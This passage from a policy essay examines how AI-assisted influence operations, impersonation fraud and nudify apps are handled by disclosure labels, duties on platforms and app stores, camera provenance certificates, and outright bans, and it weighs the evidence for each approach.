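The Russian group worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It seems to have controlled a think tank called the Social Research Center through an invented leader, "Mia Clark". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), the center's local staff produced most of its original content and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The group also spread fake audio, including a clip in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to shut off La Paz's water.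 The government had to deny it.

In the group's strangest success, which involved no deepfake, the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. The story reached the Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

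The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. The group used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the pitches to editors.

The table shows who could have labeled each item if every country involved had copied Article 50 word for word, and how much a correct label would have helped.

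| Item | How the operators made it | Who could have labeled it | What a correct label would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake audio clips | Scripts from ChatGPT; the voices may have been AI or actors | The voice tool's provider, the operators or the platform, but only if the voice was AI | A lot, because listeners would have known that the speaker was fake |
| Email to Peruvian schools | A false sender, perhaps with AI help on the text | The operators | Little, because the lie was the sender's name |
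| The think tank's research | Mostly human staff | Nobody, since there was no AI use to disclose | Nothing |
| Articles by invented journalists | Operators, with ChatGPT polishing the text | The operators; an editor's review removes the duty | Little, because the lie was the byline |
| Reports to superiors | ChatGPT | Nobody, since the operators never published them | Nothing |

Only the audio clips fit the case labeling laws are written for. In the other cases, the operators lied about who was speaking, and an AI label shows how content was made, not who sent it.

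OpenAI could follow the campaigns because the operators used ChatGPT for their office work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russians mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and that OpenAI mostly didn't see them making campaign content with it. Investigators worked out that the Russians were running the think tank because the reports covered wages, hiring and firing. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught". An earlier case began similarly in August 2026, when OpenAI traced some AI-generated social media posts to a Russian front whose website distributed copied academic work.

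OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators got around that by using VPNs to hide their location. The record of what they did with the service was still very useful. Journalists and officials also debunked individual claims, but that alone didn't reveal who was behind them.

This kind of exposure works only if the actor uses a model on a company's servers and the company looks for abuse and reports what it finds. If the Russians had written their memos with a downloaded model, OpenAI couldn't have seen them. The campaigns that the public hears about are therefore probably the more careless ones. The method also requires the company to examine customers' conversations, which honest customers may dislike. The evidence about impact is weaker still, because the operators took credit for events they hadn't caused. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that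 AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it's unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion.

Among the 30 campaigns that OpenAI has exposed, those that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The UK-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. An editor could have stopped all of them by checking the writers' identities, without knowing anything about AI.

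### Duties on gatekeepers

That editor was a gatekeeper, someone an actor must get past to reach the public. Platforms, app stores, payment firms and web hosts can also play this role. A rule that binds gatekeepers doesn't depend on the deceiver's cooperation, so it can work on people who would never label anything, provided they have to go through a gatekeeper who can recognize what they are distributing.

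China's rules require the most of platforms. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a translation in a database of AI laws, sets out three notices. Platforms must tell viewers that a file is AI-generated if it has a hidden mark, that it may be AI-generated if it has no mark but the uploader declares AI use, and that it is suspected to be AI-generated if it has neither but the platform detects signs of AI. This wording is better than a single "AI" icon because it shows viewers how strong the evidence is.

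Most deceivers would fall under the last of these notices, but a platform's duty starts only when it detects something. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports an official's explanation that detection was left optional to keep costs manageable. A platform that ran no detector could apparently comply. Some platforms do more. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, uses technical tools to find and label suspected AI videos when creators don't declare them. The official also believes that labeling has scaled up quickly since the rules began, but he was assessing his own agency's work.

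China also requires app stores to ask whether an app offers generative AI and to check its labeling materials. Users can request output without a visible label if the service first explains their duty to label it and keeps the logs for at least six months. Someone who wants to deceive people can get a video with no visible label this way but leaves a record, much as the Russians did. Someone who makes a satirical clip about an official leaves the same record, which could get them into trouble. A model running on the user's own computer sends no logs to anyone.

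From 1 January 2027, California will require social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users to detect marks that record a file's origin, show users what the marks contain and not knowingly remove them. Under a September 2026 amendment, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), platforms can ignore marks that don't comply or work with widely adopted standards. The duties should fix many of the failures in Indicator's audits, where platforms missed marks that other companies' tools had added. But they don't apply to a file with no mark, so a deceiver can avoid them by removing it. They also don't cover a video call like the one in Hong Kong.

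The state has tried to deal with unmarked files at their source. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), websites that offer generators for download must not, from the same date, knowingly host one that doesn't add marks. A site that doesn't check might not know it is hosting such a generator. Someone who wants one can look on a foreign site or get a copy from a friend. The 2025 bill counts each day as a new violation for platforms and camera makers but doesn't mention hosting sites in that sentence, so a site might owe only $5,000 for a generator it hosts all year.

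Tougher penalties on gatekeepers can encourage needless labels. A platform that risks a large fine for omitting a label and nothing for adding a needless one has the same incentive as the businesses that post Proposition 65 signs, unless the law also penalizes false labels, as China's does.

People can also use marks to discredit real footage. The California committee's analysis describes how someone could feed a genuine video into an AI tool and get it back unchanged except for a watermark. A platform that reads marks correctly would then label real footage, such as a video of a police beating, as AI-generated. A determined person can therefore get a gatekeeper that checks only for marks to either pass a fake or discredit something real.

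### Proving that something is genuine

Labels depend most on the people with the least reason to provide them. Proof of authenticity relies on honest people instead. For example, a camera adds a digital signature to a photograph when it is taken, and a photojournalist who wants readers to believe the picture keeps the signature attached. This works without the cooperation of fakers, who have no signature to show. In principle, it restores the conditions for unraveling, because honest people can easily prove that their content is authentic.

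California will require cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state from 2028 to embed provenance data by default, as far as technically feasible, though users can turn it off. Regulators can inspect a few dozen companies but not everyone who uploads content, and LexBlog notes that having few manufacturers makes enforcement easier.

How much readers learn depends on who gets a certificate. Suppose 100 shocking pictures circulate after a riot, 80 of them genuine photographs and 20 of them AI fakes.

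| Genuine pictures with a certificate | Fakes with a certificate | Chance that a certified picture is fake | Chance that an uncertified picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 75% | 27% | 11% |

In the first row, a certificate is excellent evidence that a picture is genuine, but a missing certificate is almost no evidence that it is fake, because few cameras issue one. As more cameras do, a picture without a certificate becomes suspicious, and deceivers who never joined the scheme become easier to spot. In the last row, fakers get certificates more often than honest photographers do, so readers would do better to trust pictures without one.

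That has happened before, as Edelman (2009) found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the full version of the TRUSTe study mentioned earlier. He shows that a certificate raises a reader's trust only if trustworthy applicants get it more often than untrustworthy ones. To test this, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm he advised, whose software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to count the spam and installed their downloads to check for spyware. Of 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 uncertified ones. TRUSTe had therefore certified about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

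The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. The certifier also seems to have got worse over time. None of its first 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's later measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. He argues that good early members gave the seal its reputation and worse sites then took advantage of it.

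TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants didn't earn a certificate and that every successful one had to change something first. At that rate, certifying 924 sites would have meant rejecting about 126, more than twice the 50 untrustworthy sites that got through. So TRUSTe rejected enough applicants, but Edelman found several reasons to doubt that it rejected the right ones. TRUSTe relied largely on what sites said about themselves, charged up to $7,999 a year, and had handled 3,416 complaints since 2003 without requiring any member to change anything.

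The Better Business Bureau, a stricter certifier, did better, though the difference could be luck. Three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites. But its careful checking was slow, and the program had a backlog. It issued 631 certificates in all and eventually closed to new applicants.

Cameras avoid some of this trouble because they sign every picture automatically and nobody has to review an application. But someone can display a fake on a good screen and photograph it, and the signature will correctly show that the camera took the picture. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that it hadn't taken. A certificate is useful only if the issuer can revoke it and readers' software checks for revocation.

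Certificates for human writing look more like TRUSTe. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, offers a "Human Authored" mark for books, but it relies on authors' word. No instrument can monitor a novelist at work, so the mark is only as reliable as the applicants are honest. If readers start paying more for human-written books, dishonest authors will have the strongest reason to want the mark.

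The main objection to all such schemes is that they cast doubt on honest people who have no certificates. In the third row of the table, four of the 24 uncertified pictures are genuine, and readers will reasonably doubt all four. The people who took them may own an old phone, or may have removed the data because it could identify them to the police they were filming. California doesn't require platforms to display personal information, which helps a little. Small camera makers and software firms also have to pay for the technology, although California requires only what is feasible and fits common standards. No design can completely remove the unfairness, because a missing certificate starts to harm honest people as soon as it gives readers a reason to doubt a picture. Editors can limit the harm by accepting other proof, such as a second witness or a check of the location.

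The same approach works for people. The finance employee in Hong Kong could have hung up and called the chief financial officer on a known number. The call would have taken two minutes, and this check works against any impersonator, whether or not they use AI.

### Bans and liability for the harm itself

Some laws don't require disclosure. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real photographs or AI fakes. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the part of the law that covers platforms, says that since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove such an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

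A site that ignored 20 valid removal requests could therefore owe over $1 million. That should persuade any company with a U.S. bank account to comply, but the penalty may be impossible to collect from an anonymous operator abroad. The removal duty also depends on the victim finding the image, and the victim may have to file a new request for a cropped copy. Platforms have a reason to remove too much, because the law protects them if they take down lawful material in good faith.

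The Act is better at reaching people who publish these images than people who make the tools. The FTC warned 12 nudify sites in May 2026, saying they lacked a process for victims to request removal, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). Such a process does little for a girl whose classmates made the picture on the site and shared it in a group chat. The Justice Department has gone further against sites that published the images, seizing several web domains in June 2026, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports. An owner can register a new domain but has to win back the visitors.

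The EU has banned nudifier apps. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) described the ban in May as part of a package of changes to the AI Act, and it took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Breaking one of the Act's prohibitions carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing label. The ban can work where an app needs an app store, a payment firm or European customers. It won't stop a teenager with a downloaded model, but EU countries have until June 2027 to make sharing nudified images a crime, and that law will apply to the teenager whatever tool he used.

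Fraud is already illegal everywhere, so the difficulty is finding the fraudster. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam networks that used ChatGPT to make their messages sound more engaging and less foreign. Police rarely catch the sender, but the scam may also depend on advertisements, and an advertising platform is easy to find. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to act against platforms' ad-targeting practices that may help impersonation scams, according to Newsroom America (2026). Such action would be Shavell's remedy of extending liability to a party with assets and some control. It works only if the platform could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost. Otherwise the platform will turn away small advertisers it can't easily check.

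Courts have blocked two of the three election deepfake laws that California passed in 2024, according to the committee's analysis. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, which conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The other banned people from distributing certain deceptive election material, and a federal judge found that it violated the right to free speech.

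The second case started with a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of her voice. Its maker had labeled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label. The law exempted parody only if it carried a notice in large type, and the judge found that the notice would have filled the screen. A third California law, which requires a disclosure on AI-altered campaign material, remained enforceable as of April 2026. Courts seem more willing to accept a modest disclosure requirement for political campaigns than a ban on what anyone may say about a candidate.

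Bans on tools also face court challenges. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun such apps but argues that the law is so broad that it is unconstitutional. Narrower bans have a better chance of surviving in court. A law against publishing sexual images of real people without their consent protects identifiable victims, whereas courts applying a law against deceptive political content must decide which political claims are deceptive.

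The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objects more generally to laws that single out AI content. It argues that AI labels burden honest users while deceivers ignore them, and that lawmakers should target the harm whatever tool was used. The influence campaigns support this view, because their operators did much of their damage with a false sender, false bylines and human researchers. Deceptive captions on genuine footage also support it, because no AI label covers them.

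The argument is weaker where AI changes who can do the harm. Making a convincing fake nude of a classmate used to take skill and many hours, but with a nudify app a 14-year-old can do it in a minute from a photograph. A law that applies only once he publishes the image leaves the app available to others. An AI-specific rule makes sense when a single company supplies the means to many people, the company can be found, and the tool has few legitimate uses. Nudify apps meet all three conditions. General-purpose image generators have many legitimate uses, so a duty to block certain requests is easier to defend for them than a ban.

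The table shows which instruments have some influence over each actor and where that influence ends. None of them can reach a person who runs a downloaded model at home until that person shares the output.

| Actor | Disclosure rule | Gatekeeper duty | Proof of authenticity | Ban or liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster who impersonates someone | Ignored | Useful at banks, payment firms and advertising platforms; weak on calls | Strong if the victim checks with the real person | Fraud law applies, but police must find the fraudster |
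| Foreign influence campaign | Ignored, and often irrelevant | Model providers can spot careless users; editors can check authors; platforms can catch marked audio and video | Useful for recordings and for authors' identities | Weak abroad; free-speech limits in the United States |
| Maker of a nudify app | Doesn't reduce the harm | Strong at app stores and payment firms | No use | Strong if the maker has assets or needs a regulated market |
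| Person who posts abusive images | Doesn't reduce the harm | Removal within 48 hours in the United States, once the victim asks | No use | Criminal penalties if police can identify the person |
| Private user of a downloaded model | Often exempt, and can strip out the marks | Only when the user posts something, and only if the platform can detect it | Grows stronger as more cameras sign genuine footage | Only when the user publishes, defrauds or threatens someone |
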